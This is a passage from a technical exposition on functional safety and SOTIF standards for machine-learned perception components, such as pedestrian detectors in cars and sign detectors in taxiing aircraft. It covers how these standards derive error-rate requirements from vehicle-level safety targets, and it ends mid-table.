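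For the camera detector, the chain of definitions ends at "pedestrian", which Salay and colleagues, drawing on this work, doubt that anyone can specify completely. But the argument of Spanfelner and colleagues is about functions based on radar, video and ultrasound, not neural networks, and they regard the weakness as unavoidable however much sensors and computers improve. A hand-written pedestrian detector would have the same incomplete specification, so replacing the network with ordinary code would not solve the problem. Spanfelner and colleagues also observe that ISO 26262 uses probabilities to handle incomplete knowledge of hardware but has no comparable method for incomplete models of traffic.

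### Partial specifications and data requirements

Engineers can still check some requirements in an incomplete specification, but Salay and Czarnecki would first have a team ask whether it needs machine learning at all. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but in their view "detect obstacles within 10 metres" does, and programmers can implement it with laser or radar sensors. The broader requirement is enough for avoiding people, but not if a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to identify which one is a person.

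If the team does need a trained model, Salay and Czarnecki replace the requirement for a full specification with two documents. One is the strongest partial specification of behaviour that the team can write, made up of rules that must hold for every input, including inputs that nobody has collected. The rules can take several forms:

- A necessary condition holds for every pedestrian, such as a maximum height.
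- A sufficient condition holds only for pedestrians, such as having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. If the detector ignores such an object, it has made a mistake.
- An invariant is a change to the input that should leave the output as it was. If F is the function that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian and g adds snow to the image, then F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

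The height rule can expose a false alarm but not a miss, so it would not have helped the woman in the dark coat. The rule about arms and legs could expose a miss, but Salay and Czarnecki point out that it defines one unspecifiable concept in terms of others. To apply it, a program has to recognise a leg, which may be no easier than recognising a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body with a wire-frame model instead, although developers would still have to train part of that model on examples.

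Invariants avoid this difficulty because testers can use them without defining a pedestrian. They can take images in which the detector finds people beside parked vans, reduce the light or add glare, and check whether it still finds them. This might well have revealed the detector's weakness before release. Passing the test on thousands of images would still not prove that the invariant holds for all images, and a detector that misses a person in both versions of an image also satisfies it.

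The other document sets requirements for the training, validation and test data. The data must cover the intended inputs and include more examples of the riskier ones, so that the model makes fewer errors on them. For example, a team could require 5,000 images of people half hidden at dusk, and an assessor could count them. This restores some of the checking that the V-model depends on. But the assessor is checking only the data, and a detector trained on all 5,000 images may still miss a half-hidden person at dusk.

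### What ISO's newer documents add

Standards committees have started to identify which uses of AI the older standards can handle. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives each application a technology class, based on how far engineers can show that the AI technology complies with existing functional safety standards, and a usage level, based on the effect the AI can have on the final system. Together they give a qualitative indication of risk, so a network that triggers the brakes would presumably rank as riskier than the same network used only to help engineers choose test images.

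*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes Class I as AI technology for which ISO 26262 is sufficient. A trained model can come close to meeting this description if it represents a relationship that scientists already understand. ISO/IEC explain that such a model can be transparent and complete enough for engineers to show that it is compatible with functional safety requirements. A small network that estimates braking distance from speed and road friction might qualify, since engineers can compare it with the physics. They have no such theory of what pedestrians look like in photographs, so the pedestrian detector can hardly belong in Class I.

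Where engineers cannot show compliance directly, ISO/IEC offer a three-stage realization principle. At each stage of building and running the AI system, the engineers select the properties that the application needs and derive acceptance criteria for them. Annex A covers how to apply IEC 61508-3, the software part of the industrial standard, to the elements of AI technology. ISO/IEC present it as an example of extending the known measures against systematic failures to functions derived more from data than from a specification. The annex is informative, so nobody has to comply with it, and ISO/IEC leave binding requirements to a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

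ISO/PAS 8800 is the counterpart for cars. Its Annex C is an informative gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and its main clauses indicate where ISO found that the older standard needed tailoring or extending. They cover deriving safety requirements for AI, the life cycle of data sets, safety analysis focused on insufficiencies, and monitoring after release. Another annex is about identifying software units inside a neural network. This matters because Part 6 of ISO 26262 assigns many techniques to units, and a network has no obvious ones.

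The larger change is in the introduction, where ISO concedes that AI has too many applications and develops too quickly for a standard to give detailed requirements for the process or the product. The document therefore concentrates on principles for an assurance argument that each project has to write. Part 6 of ISO 26262 gives a team a table of techniques for each ASIL, whereas under this document the team must choose its own techniques and justify why they are enough.

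### The requirements that stay in force

The fault-based requirements still apply in full wherever people can specify exactly what a part should do. For a learned component, this includes the hardware, the code that runs the network, the tools that produce the network and the records of its development.

The processor and memory can fail in the same ways as before, so the failure-rate targets and the rules for detecting hardware faults apply unchanged. Radlak and colleagues add that a team running its model on custom hardware must also consider Part 5, on hardware development, when designing the model, because the hardware can limit how far engineers can optimise the algorithm.

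The inference code, which applies the trained parameters to each new image, is an ordinary program with an exact specification. For given parameters and a given image, it must produce the result of a defined series of calculations. Coding rules, reviews, branch coverage and tests of timing and memory use therefore apply to it, as they do to the routines that resize images and track boxes. Full coverage of this code is still worth having, but it is not evidence that the detector recognises people.

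Back-to-back testing of this code needs some care. Salay and Czarnecki class the back-to-back test between model and code as inapplicable to learned components, apparently because "model" there means a design from which engineers generate the code. Radlak and colleagues nevertheless recommend a back-to-back test between the network in the training software and the version that runs in the car. Developers often train in Python and write the in-car program in C++, and a mistake in the conversion could alter the results. Noticeably different boxes for the same image indicate a fault, but the test passes if both versions miss the woman.

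ISO 26262 already requires confidence in software tools, such as compilers, that could introduce an error into the product. Training software can also introduce errors, and these would be in the model's parameters, where no reviewer could see them. ISO devotes a full clause to AI development frameworks and other tools. The risk is greater when a design relies on two networks to check each other. Radlak and colleagues note that if developers build both networks with the same framework, a fault in its code for a common type of layer could affect both.

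Configuration control, the practice of recording exactly which version of every item went into a product, has to cover more items for a trained model. Aravantinos and Diehl warn that developers easily lose track of which version of a data set produced a given network. To reproduce the detector, the team has to keep the data, the architecture and the training settings, including the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware used for training. Radlak and colleagues also require developers to freeze the parameters before unit testing begins. A measured miss rate of 2% applies only to the parameters that were tested, so the developers have to measure it again after any retraining.

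## How does a safety argument start from performance limits instead of faults?

A team working under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), assumes that every part works as designed and looks for situations in which the vehicle is still unsafe. The standard covers functions that depend on situational awareness, meaning an adequate picture of the surroundings built from complex sensors and algorithms. It mentions emergency intervention systems, so the pedestrian detector and the braking it triggers are within its scope.

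Many other learned components fall outside ISO 21448. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers but ISO 21448 does not. Such a controller can also have performance limits, perhaps with an unusual fuel, but it doesn't have to perceive a road. ISO 21448 is also not intended for existing functions, such as airbags, that have well-trusted test methods.

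### Hazards without a fault

The team first specifies the function, here braking for any pedestrian in the car's path, and its operational design domain, which for this car excludes snow. The team then lists how the car could hurt someone with nothing broken, such as by failing to brake for a person or by braking hard on a clear road. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the team does not confine this analysis to the design domain, which makes sense because some drivers will take the car out in snow.

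The team may drop a dangerous behaviour from the analysis only if every hazard it leads to is generally controllable or causes no harm. Braking on a clear road stays in the analysis because the driver behind may be unable to stop. Missing a pedestrian also stays in, because the system exists for moments when the car's own driver has not braked, so the team cannot count on that driver to prevent the collision.

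This screening is cruder than the ASIL scheme. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that it ignores exposure and records severity and controllability only as zero or not zero. ISO gives no general reason why this is enough. They also found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of "hazard" and "triggering condition" rely on the term. They suggest defining it as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A team can probably list dangers without these definitions, but to calculate a risk it has to know which events to count.

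### The acceptance criterion

For each dangerous behaviour that remains, the team sets an acceptance criterion, the level of residual risk it will tolerate. ISO lists four bases for one:

- GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") compares the new system with an established one.
- A positive risk balance means that the system prevents more harm than it causes.
- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") obliges the team to keep reducing the risk until the effort is out of proportion to the gain.
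- Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

These criteria can lead to different decisions about the same car. Suppose cars without automatic braking injure 100 pedestrians per billion kilometres. An older braking system reduces this to 70 but injures 5 people through needless braking, for a total of 75. The new detector reduces it to 60 but injures 12 through needless braking, for a total of 72. GAMAB permits the new detector because 72 is less than 75, even though needless braking now injures more than twice as many people. A positive risk balance would permit any system with a total below 100, even one much worse than the new detector. Under ALARP, passing both comparisons is not enough. If a cheap radar check would cut the 12 injuries to 4, the team has to add it. MEM doesn't count the injuries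 prevented, so it could rule out a system that prevents more deaths than it causes.

The bases also need different evidence. GAMAB is little help for a new kind of function because no comparable system exists to supply a criterion. For a positive risk balance, the team must estimate how much harm the system will prevent, and must do so before anyone has driven with it.

Totals can also hide who bears the risk. A detector that improves on average but often misses wheelchair users could pass both GAMAB and the risk balance. To guard against this, ISO requires, in a passage Putze and colleagues quote, that the team not only meet the acceptance criteria but also know of no scenario that could lead to "unreasonable risk for specific road users". The requirement protects wheelchair users only if the team has tested with them.

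In an example from ISO, needless emergency braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. The limit is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year divided by the number of rear-end collisions. If the figures were 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the system could brake needlessly at most once every two million kilometres. ISO suggests using the upper bound for the distance and the lower bound for the collisions, which makes the limit stricter. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this criterion as a positive risk balance. They call the comparison conservative because not every needless braking ends in a collision, but note that it also overlooks the rear-end collisions that the system can't prevent.

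A criterion for missed pedestrians is harder to set this way. When the detector misses someone, the driver is in the same position as in a car without the system, so the miss counts in a risk balance only as harm not prevented. But if drivers come to rely on the system, a miss can also add risk. The ISO standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the team has to consider a driver who looks at a phone because the car can brake by itself.

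A team may also do all of this without numbers. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO strongly encourages quantitative criteria but never requires them. This leaves a lot of freedom, given that German rules for vehicles with autonomous driving functions accept compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

The team next looks for what could make the detector go wrong. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes the aids that ISO offers, including a list of scenario factors, cause tree analysis and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In cause tree analysis, engineers work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In STPA, they study how the system's interactions with its surroundings can go wrong. The paper notes that ISO recommends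 exploratory methods like STPA when those interactions are poorly understood.

For the pedestrian detector, the analysis might produce these candidates:

| Insufficiency | Triggering condition |
|---|---|
| The camera cannot record very bright and very dark areas in one image | Low sun behind a person in dark clothes |
| The network learned mostly from fully visible people | A person half hidden by a parked van |
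| The training images contain few unusual postures | A person bending over a pushchair wheel |
| The network relies on outline more than depth | A life-size advertisement on a bus shelter |

The last of these would cause needless braking, and the other three would cause a missed detection. All four are guesses until someone tests them. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) proposes running the function with and without a candidate condition. If the condition makes the output worse, it is a real triggering condition, and testers can vary it to find the threshold at which it matters. For example, they might find that the detector misses 2% of pedestrians when the sun is more than 15 degrees above the horizon and 11% when it is at 8 degrees.

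Conditions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. The woman in the dark coat, for example, was also half hidden and had the sun behind her. With 20 candidate conditions there are 190 pairs and 1,140 combinations of three, so a team that tests each condition separately has covered little of what can happen.

### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

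| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person on a crossing at noon | A person in a dark coat against low sun |
| Unknown | A person carrying a mattress, whom the detector would find | A person in a carnival costume, whom it would miss |

The examples in the bottom row stop being unknown once somebody thinks of them. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes the standard's main goal as minimising unknown hazardous scenarios.

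If a test driver meets the person in costume and the car doesn't react, that scenario becomes known, but it remains hazardous until the team changes something. ISO offers several options. Engineers can improve the system, for instance by adding radar or retraining the network. They can also restrict the function, hand control to the driver, or take measures against misuse.

Restrictions suit some functions better than others. An operator can keep a driverless taxi in the depot when the sun is low. But if engineers switch off emergency braking in low sun, they prevent needless braking but also stop protecting the pedestrians the detector would have found.

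After any change, the team updates the specification and repeats the process. Retraining can make a known, harmless scenario hazardous, and nobody will notice unless the testers rerun the old tests.

When the team thinks no more changes are needed, it plans how to show that the car meets the acceptance criteria. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers break a criterion down into validation targets for separate classes of scenario, each with its own required coverage and statistical confidence.

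For known scenarios, engineers test sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the whole system. They could show the detector recorded images of people in low sun, feed simulated detections to the braking software, and then drive the car towards a dummy on a test track at dusk. They can't script tests for unknown scenarios, so ISO recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests, although the distance needed can be impractically long.

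The team then reviews the results, argues that the residual risk is acceptable, and recommends for or against release. The manufacturer also has to monitor cars on the road and check whether the risk estimate was accurate. If the team expected one needless braking in every three million kilometres and drivers report one in every million, the team has to start the work again.

### From conditions to limits on errors

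A team that knows low sun causes misses still has to find out how many are too many. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) presents a way to do this. STEAM is a cause-and-effect model that adds time to the one in ISO 21448. The car can usually make up for a miss in one image by braking harder afterwards, but not for a long series of misses. MoSAFE is a method for calculating which series are dangerous.

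Engineers start from the collision and work back to how long braking can be interrupted before it happens. In the paper's example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and should stop five metres behind it. Using a model of the car's motion, the engineers calculate that the shortest interruption that leads to contact is 1.97 seconds in total. After more than 3.57 seconds, the collision could fall into the highest severity class.

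Engineers then work back through the tracking software, which never adds misses of its own. At ten images a second, the approach spans up to 150 images, and fewer than 19 misses cannot cause a collision in this model. The calculation stops at the neural network because engineers can describe the tracker's logic exactly but not the network's. They instead limit how often the network may produce a dangerous series of misses, and testers measure whether it stays within that limit.

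Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on a real driving system with a laser-based detector in a detailed simulator. Their model predicted that up to 16 missed frames in a row would be safe. They deleted detections at the most dangerous moment of the approach and ran the simulation 100 times for each number of missed frames. With 23 missed frames there were no collisions, with 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed every time. The model underestimated the safe number of missed frames mainly because it assumed the car accelerates as hard as it can while it fails to see the obstacle.

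They conclude that a team can control the risk in this scenario by limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 consecutive frames. This threshold is a better basis for a requirement than a number engineers choose by feel. But no collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so a careful team might prefer the model's lower figure. The threshold also applies only to a stationary vehicle visible from a distance. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van leaves time for far fewer misses.

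Testers then estimate how often the dangerous series occurs under different driving conditions and weight each result by how often cars meet those conditions. If it occurs in one of 100 approaches to a half-hidden person in low sun, and a car makes such an approach every 50,000 kilometres, the rate is one dangerous series in five million kilometres. In clear daylight it might occur in only one of 100,000 approaches, but if a car makes an approach every 50 kilometres, the rate is the same. The team has to add up these rates and compare the sum with the acceptance criterion.

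ISO asks the team to identify triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary. A network may miss a person because of the background, or because of image noise that nobody can describe. To prove that glare caused a miss, testers might need a second image that is identical except for the glare. In their view, a measured error rate for each set of conditions is enough, whatever caused the errors.

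This is convincing for estimating the risk but less so for reducing it, because engineers who don't know the cause of a miss don't know which training images to collect. An average miss rate for low sun can also hide a much higher rate for people in dark coats. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that lists of known triggering conditions can help a team decide how to divide up the conditions.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

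The main objection to this approach is that a team can't test scenarios it has never thought of. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* calls the number of triggering conditions in the real world infinite. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the problem of a "heavy tail", in which many kinds of event are each very rare but together fairly common. Finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might then be too expensive, even if all the evidence on the known ones looks good.

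One reply is that the team doesn't have to count the unknown scenarios if it can estimate how often cars will meet one. Good published a method for this kind of problem in 1953, now known as Good-Turing estimation, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to machine-learning systems in use. The formula is

P(the next event is of an unseen type) ≈ N₁ ÷ N

where N is the number of events in the log and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. Suppose test drivers log 400 events in which a pedestrian was hard to see, and engineers sort them into types. If 20 of the events are of a type that appears only once, the next event has about a 20 ÷ 400 = 5% chance of being of a type that nobody has logged.

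This works because the next event is in much the same position as each event already in the log. Of the 400 logged events, 20 are of a type that appears only once, so 5% of the events would have been new to a team that had seen all the others. The chance that the next event will be of a new type is therefore also about 5%. The estimate is rough, since another 400 events could easily contain 14 or 26 types that appear only once.

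Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how often events occur. If a car meets one event every 1,000 kilometres, it meets an unseen type about every 20,000 kilometres. A million cars that each cover 10,000 kilometres a year would have half a million such encounters annually. Many would be harmless, as the formula estimates how often new types of event occur, not how often the detector fails on them.

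The formula also doesn't give the number of unseen types. The 5% could consist of 50 types or 50,000. A few more months of driving might find most of the 50, but if there were 50,000, each discovery would barely lower the figure. The objection about the heavy tail therefore still holds in practice, because a team may be able to measure how much it has not seen but lack the time or money to find it. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the estimate to situations with some data but less than a chosen minimum, which is useful because a single logged example is hardly enough to test a detector.

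The estimate fails if future driving differs from the driving in the log. Events from a dry summer are a poor guide to those in November, and a log from before electric scooters became common would not have helped anyone anticipate them. The estimate also fails if the events are not independent. If the 400 events come from a few trips past the same building site, most types will appear many times and the estimate will be too low.

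The estimate also depends on how engineers define a type. It is 100% if they describe events in so much detail that each one is unique, and probably zero if they use only "day" and "night". A low estimate therefore means little unless they defined the types beforehand and made them fine enough to separate situations that the detector handles differently.

If the car records an event only when the detector finds a person, it will never log the pedestrians the detector misses, however far it drives. The team then needs another way to notice them, such as a second sensor or a record of every time the driver brakes hard and the system does not.

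## How does a safety target for the vehicle become a requirement on the model?

An acceptance criterion limits the harm that a whole car may cause, for example in injuries per hour of driving. But the team that trains the pedestrian detector measures how often the network misses a person in a test image. Engineers have to convert one figure into the other, and ISO 21448 offers little guidance on how to do so. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard refers to "performance targets" for parts of a system without defining the term.

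### From injuries to missed encounters

Take some invented numbers. The team accepts at most one injury in 10 million hours of driving. Once every 10 hours, a car has a critical encounter, in which it will hit a pedestrian unless someone or something intervenes. The detector is not the only protection, since the driver may brake or the pedestrian may jump back. These other protections fail once in 1,000 encounters. The injury rate is then

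injury rate = encounter rate × P(detector misses) × P(other protections fail)

and the limit for the detector follows by division:

P(detector misses) ≤ 10⁻⁷ ÷ (10⁻¹ × 10⁻³) = 10⁻³

The detector may miss at most 1 encounter in 1,000. At that rate, it misses 1,000 of the million encounters in 10 million hours, and the other protections fail in one of those 1,000.

The formula weights the chance of an error by how often the car encounters the situation where the error matters, as in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method.

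The result is only as good as the assumptions behind it:

- Cars have critical encounters at the assumed rate. A delivery van in a city centre might have one every hour, and its detector could then miss only 1 in 10,000.
- The other protections fail equally often whether or not the detector has missed the person. But low sun can dazzle the driver as well as the camera. If the driver failed in 1 of every 50 encounters that the detector missed, the injury rate would be 20 times the limit.
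- Missed pedestrians may use up the whole allowance, so needless braking and broken hardware get no share of it.
- Every encounter in which all protections fail causes one injury, whatever the car's speed.
- The encounters in the tests resemble those on the road.

The third assumption is rarely true. In their braking example, Czarnecki and Kuwajima also consider a car that brakes too gently because it underestimates its own speed. When two such causes are rare and independent, the probability of hazardous braking is close to the sum of their probabilities, so engineers have to divide the allowed probability between them.

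### Missed frames and missed encounters

The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to encounters, but developers usually report misses per frame (a single camera image). Suppose the camera takes ten frames of the pedestrian before it is too late to brake, and one detection is enough to trigger the brakes. A detector that misses 10% of frames can still meet the limit if its misses are independent, so that a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely. It then misses all ten frames with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in 10 billion encounters.

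Now suppose that 1% of pedestrians are of a kind the detector always misses, such as people in dark coats against low sun. It fails in at least 1 encounter in 100, ten times the limit. Its miss rate per frame can still be 10%, if it misses everyone else in about 9.1% of frames. The table compares four detectors that all miss 10% of frames:

| How the misses are distributed | Ten misses in a row | Within 1 in 1,000? |
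|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 10 billion | Yes |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss half the time | About 1 in 5,100 | Yes |
| After a miss, the next frame is a miss 90% of the time | About 1 in 26 | No |
| 1% of pedestrians always missed, the rest independently | About 1 in 100 | No |

A detector with a lower miss rate per frame can still fail in more encounters. Suppose the network always misses the same 1% of pedestrians and finds everyone else in every frame. Its miss rate per frame is 1%, but it fails in 100 million times as many encounters as the detector in the top row, which misses ten times as many frames.

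Counting whole encounters solves this problem, but the resulting miss rate is still an average over conditions. Suppose 1 encounter in 50 happens in low sun, and the detector misses 1 in 25 of those and 1 in 5,000 of the rest. The overall miss rate is just under 1 in 1,000, so the detector passes. For someone who drives west every evening and has half of their encounters in low sun, the miss rate is about 1 in 50.

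The team can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each condition, but it then has to test under each one. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* reviews earlier work on deriving such targets and finds that none of it examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

### Needless braking

The braking software ignores boxes whose confidence score is below a threshold. If the team lowers the threshold, the car brakes for some pedestrians it would have missed, but also for more shadows and advertisements. The following numbers, again invented, are for a million hours of driving, assuming that 1 in 50 needless emergency stops injures someone in a rear-end collision.

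| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Missed encounters | 100 | 50 |
| Injured pedestrians | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Needless emergency stops | 2 | 20 |
| Injuries in rear-end collisions | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| All injuries | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The lower threshold halves the misses but triples the injuries. The higher one meets the limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters but still results in more than one injury per 10 million hours, because that limit makes no allowance for injuries from needless braking. If the team reserves 0.04 injuries per million hours for the rear-end collisions that needless braking causes, the detector may miss only about 1 encounter in 1,700.

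Adding up injuries also gives a pedestrian's broken leg the same weight as a sore neck in the car behind. If the team counts a pedestrian injury as ten times as bad as a rear-end injury, the higher threshold scores 1.04 and the lower one 0.90, so the lower threshold is now the safer choice. The test results are the same in both comparisons, so the ranking depends on a value judgement that the team ought to write down.

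The ratio of misses to false alarms also depends on how often pedestrians appear. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes will produce two misses for every false alarm if half the test images contain a pedestrian. On a road where only 1 scene in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, the same detector will raise about 500 false alarms for every miss.

Petty (2025) addresses both points with a safety score for classifiers:

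score = A ÷ (A + B)

A is the weighted number of correct classifications, and B is the weighted number of wrong ones. Experts estimate the weights and the proportion of positive cases from the expected use, and testers supply only the two error rates. Petty makes this change because the usual version of the score takes the proportion from the test set, so it doesn't measure performance at any other proportion.

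The score is more useful for comparing detectors than for showing that one is safe. On a road where 999 scenes in 1,000 are empty, a detector that never finds anybody scores 0.999 if all the weights are equal, because A includes every empty scene the detector correctly ignored.

Errors of the same type can also differ in their consequences. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking model, a car that always brakes 14% more gently than required overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. With a 50% shortfall, it overshoots by less than two metres, which is still safe because the car aims to stop five metres short. A perception error that led to such a shortfall would count as an error in an accuracy figure but would not harm anyone.

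They suggest setting an upper bound on the crash rate for each severity class. In their example, the lowest class covers impacts of up to 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h) and the highest covers those above 10.3 metres per second (37 km/h). These boundaries apply to belted people in the front seats of a car that hits another vehicle. A pedestrian has no such protection, so a team would need different boundaries for the detector.

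### A worked derivation from aviation

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a derivation of this kind, from an aircraft-level objective to the metrics of a neural network. His example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. It can also brake automatically, but Pai leaves that function out, so the pilots remain the main protection and the alert helps them if they are distracted.

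Pai starts from a published 2024 case study of the system. A malfunction of the alert counts as a "minor" failure condition, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of failures lead to the unwanted event, to divide such an objective among the parts of a system. The study allotted 0.0004 per flight to signs that the network misses. Because an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, the learned component is allowed half of that, 0.0002 per sign.

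Pai also corrects the fault tree. The 2024 study treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, but Pai counts it as a malfunction because the system can be working and available and still give no alert when one is due. He then adds the learned component's poor performance to the tree as a basic event, although recommended practice reserves basic events for random hardware failures.

The component has twelve images in which to find each sign. This number depends on how fast the network processes images and how much time it has. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and the network must detect a sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft travels about 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or a little over a second, for detection.

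Pai reduces the network's behaviour to a row of twelve hits and misses. A simple rule, which runs after the network, confirms the sign if the row contains at least six hits in any order. The component therefore fails if it has seven or more misses. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, then

P(sign not confirmed) = sum over i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

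where C(12, i) is the number of ways to place i misses among twelve images. At p = 0.1 the result is about 0.00005, a quarter of the permitted 0.0002. It reaches the limit at p ≈ 0.124.

The miss probability p allowed for the network depends on the confirmation rule. It may be at most about 0.087 if the rule requires seven hits, but about 0.177 if it requires only five. The 2024 study also chose five hits but allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19, because it used an approximation (the Poisson distribution) where Pai uses the exact formula.

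He states ten requirements, some of which express the same limit once for hits and once for misses. Without the duplicates they are:

| Applies to | Metric | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole component | Probability of not confirming a sign, per taxi operation | Below 0.0002 |
| Confirmation rule | Hits needed in twelve images | At least 6 |
| Network | Miss probability per image | At most 0.1 |
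| Network | Tolerable miss ratio | At most 0.187 |
| Network | Generalisation error | At most 0.124 |
| Network | Miss rate on the test set | At most 0.1 |

The generalisation error is the network's true error rate over all the images it will process. Pai proves that for a binary classifier it equals the failure probability, if each wrong answer counts as one failure and each right answer as none. Nobody can measure this error exactly, so testers estimate it from the test set, with the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 as their margin. Pai allows an estimation error of half that gap, which requires at least 26,393 independent samples.

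The tolerable miss ratio is harder to interpret. Pai adds one standard deviation to the average number of misses and divides by twelve, which gives a ratio equivalent to 2.2 misses in twelve images. But a network that just meets the 10% limit, with independent misses, has three or more misses in about one sequence in nine, so the ratio can't be a limit for every sequence. The confirmation rule allows up to six misses anyway.

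### What the aircraft example assumes

Pai assumes that the camera works and is calibrated, that the data arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that pre-processing adds nothing misleading to the images. He also assumes that the surroundings contain nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign, which removes false alarms from the calculation. A rule that needs only five hits looks attractive because it allows a weaker network, but it would probably also confirm more signs that do not exist, which the formula does not include. Pai acknowledges that this omission makes his requirements too optimistic.

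He also acknowledges that the misses are not independent, since all twelve images show the same sign. He responds that the formula serves only to set requirements, and that testers must verify all ten on real, correlated image sequences.

The defence works only if testers check the requirement on the whole component. Imagine a network that always misses 1 sign in 1,000, perhaps because the sign is faded, and misses 5% of the images of the other signs. Its miss rate per image is about 5.1%, well within the limit of 10%, but it fails to confirm 1 sign in 1,000, which is five times the permitted rate. A team that tests only on single images would approve it. Pai argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", which is true of the formula but not of a network that always misses certain signs.

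The miss probability can also change with the surroundings. Pai proposes that the team describe the operational design domain carefully and rely on the figure only while it expects the mix of inputs to remain stable. He leaves full validation of the method to later research.

### Contracts and failure modes

Automotive researchers have used safety contracts for the same purpose. A contract lists assumptions about the learned component's inputs and the guarantees the component must meet when those assumptions hold, which are A and G in Burton's formula. For the pedestrian detector, the assumptions might cover the quality of the camera signal. The guarantee might be that the detector correctly and confidently detects 95% of pedestrians within a certain distance, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios. Engineers choose the percentage based on how many errors the tracker and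 the other sensors can compensate for.

Requiring errors to be spread evenly is valuable because it rules out the blind spot that Pai's per-image limit allows. The percentage has a weaker basis. Pai finds that this line of work justifies its choice of metrics but gives little explanation of how their values follow from the safety objectives. A team could combine the approaches by deriving the number as Pai does and taking the condition on how errors are distributed from a contract.

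Another approach starts from the ways a classifier can fail. In its guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to link a model's performance metrics to the safety assessment, but according to Pai the guidance does not explain how to derive valid requirements. In *AI Safety*, a rotorcraft conference paper, Ranieri, Lecis and Castaldi (2025) connect the metrics of a binary classifier directly to its failure mode and use this connection to set safety requirements that guide development.

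This idea shows which of the pedestrian detector's metrics belong in a safety requirement. The miss rate corresponds to "no braking when needed", and the false alarm rate to "braking when not needed". Precision, the share of reported pedestrians who are really there, corresponds to neither. It falls when the car moves from a busy street to an empty road, even if the detector behaves the same. Engineers who start from failure modes also assess needless braking from the start. For a camera that delivers a stream of images, though, they still need a step like Pai's twelve-image rule to get from single classifications to whole encounters.

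### The dispute over failure probabilities for software

All these methods assign a failure probability to software, which many safety engineers consider a mistake. Pai explains that DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware deliberately avoid such probabilities and rely on development assurance instead. The usual objection is that software fails systematically rather than at random. Critics can add that a team given a permitted failure rate may be tempted to stop looking for mistakes once its tests show a rate below the limit.

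Kläs and colleagues accept that software fails systematically but argue that a learned component can still have a numerical failure target. IEC 61508 already sets such a target for the safety function as a whole. The target is a failure rate for functions that run continuously, such as collision avoidance, and a failure probability for functions that act on demand, such as a manual shutdown. Since the remaining systematic faults also make the function fail, Kläs and colleagues derive the component's target from the function's, using ordinary methods such as fault trees. In their view, careful construction and analysis help a team reach the target but provide no evidence of how often the remaining faults will become active.

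Pai, like Burton, defines the failure probability by how often the network meets inputs that it gets wrong. The aviation objection is therefore correct about the network in isolation, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without a failure probability. Process rigour can replace a failure rate when engineers can trace code to complete requirements, and nobody can do that for the detector's parameters. Leaving the detector out of the fault tree would mean assuming that it never fails, which its test results disprove.

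A number for the component is still not a number for the test report. Kläs and colleagues show the difference with their stop-sign recogniser and its limit of 0.002. Each further consideration changes the failure rate that the team may find in its tests:

| Consideration added | Permitted failure rate in tests |
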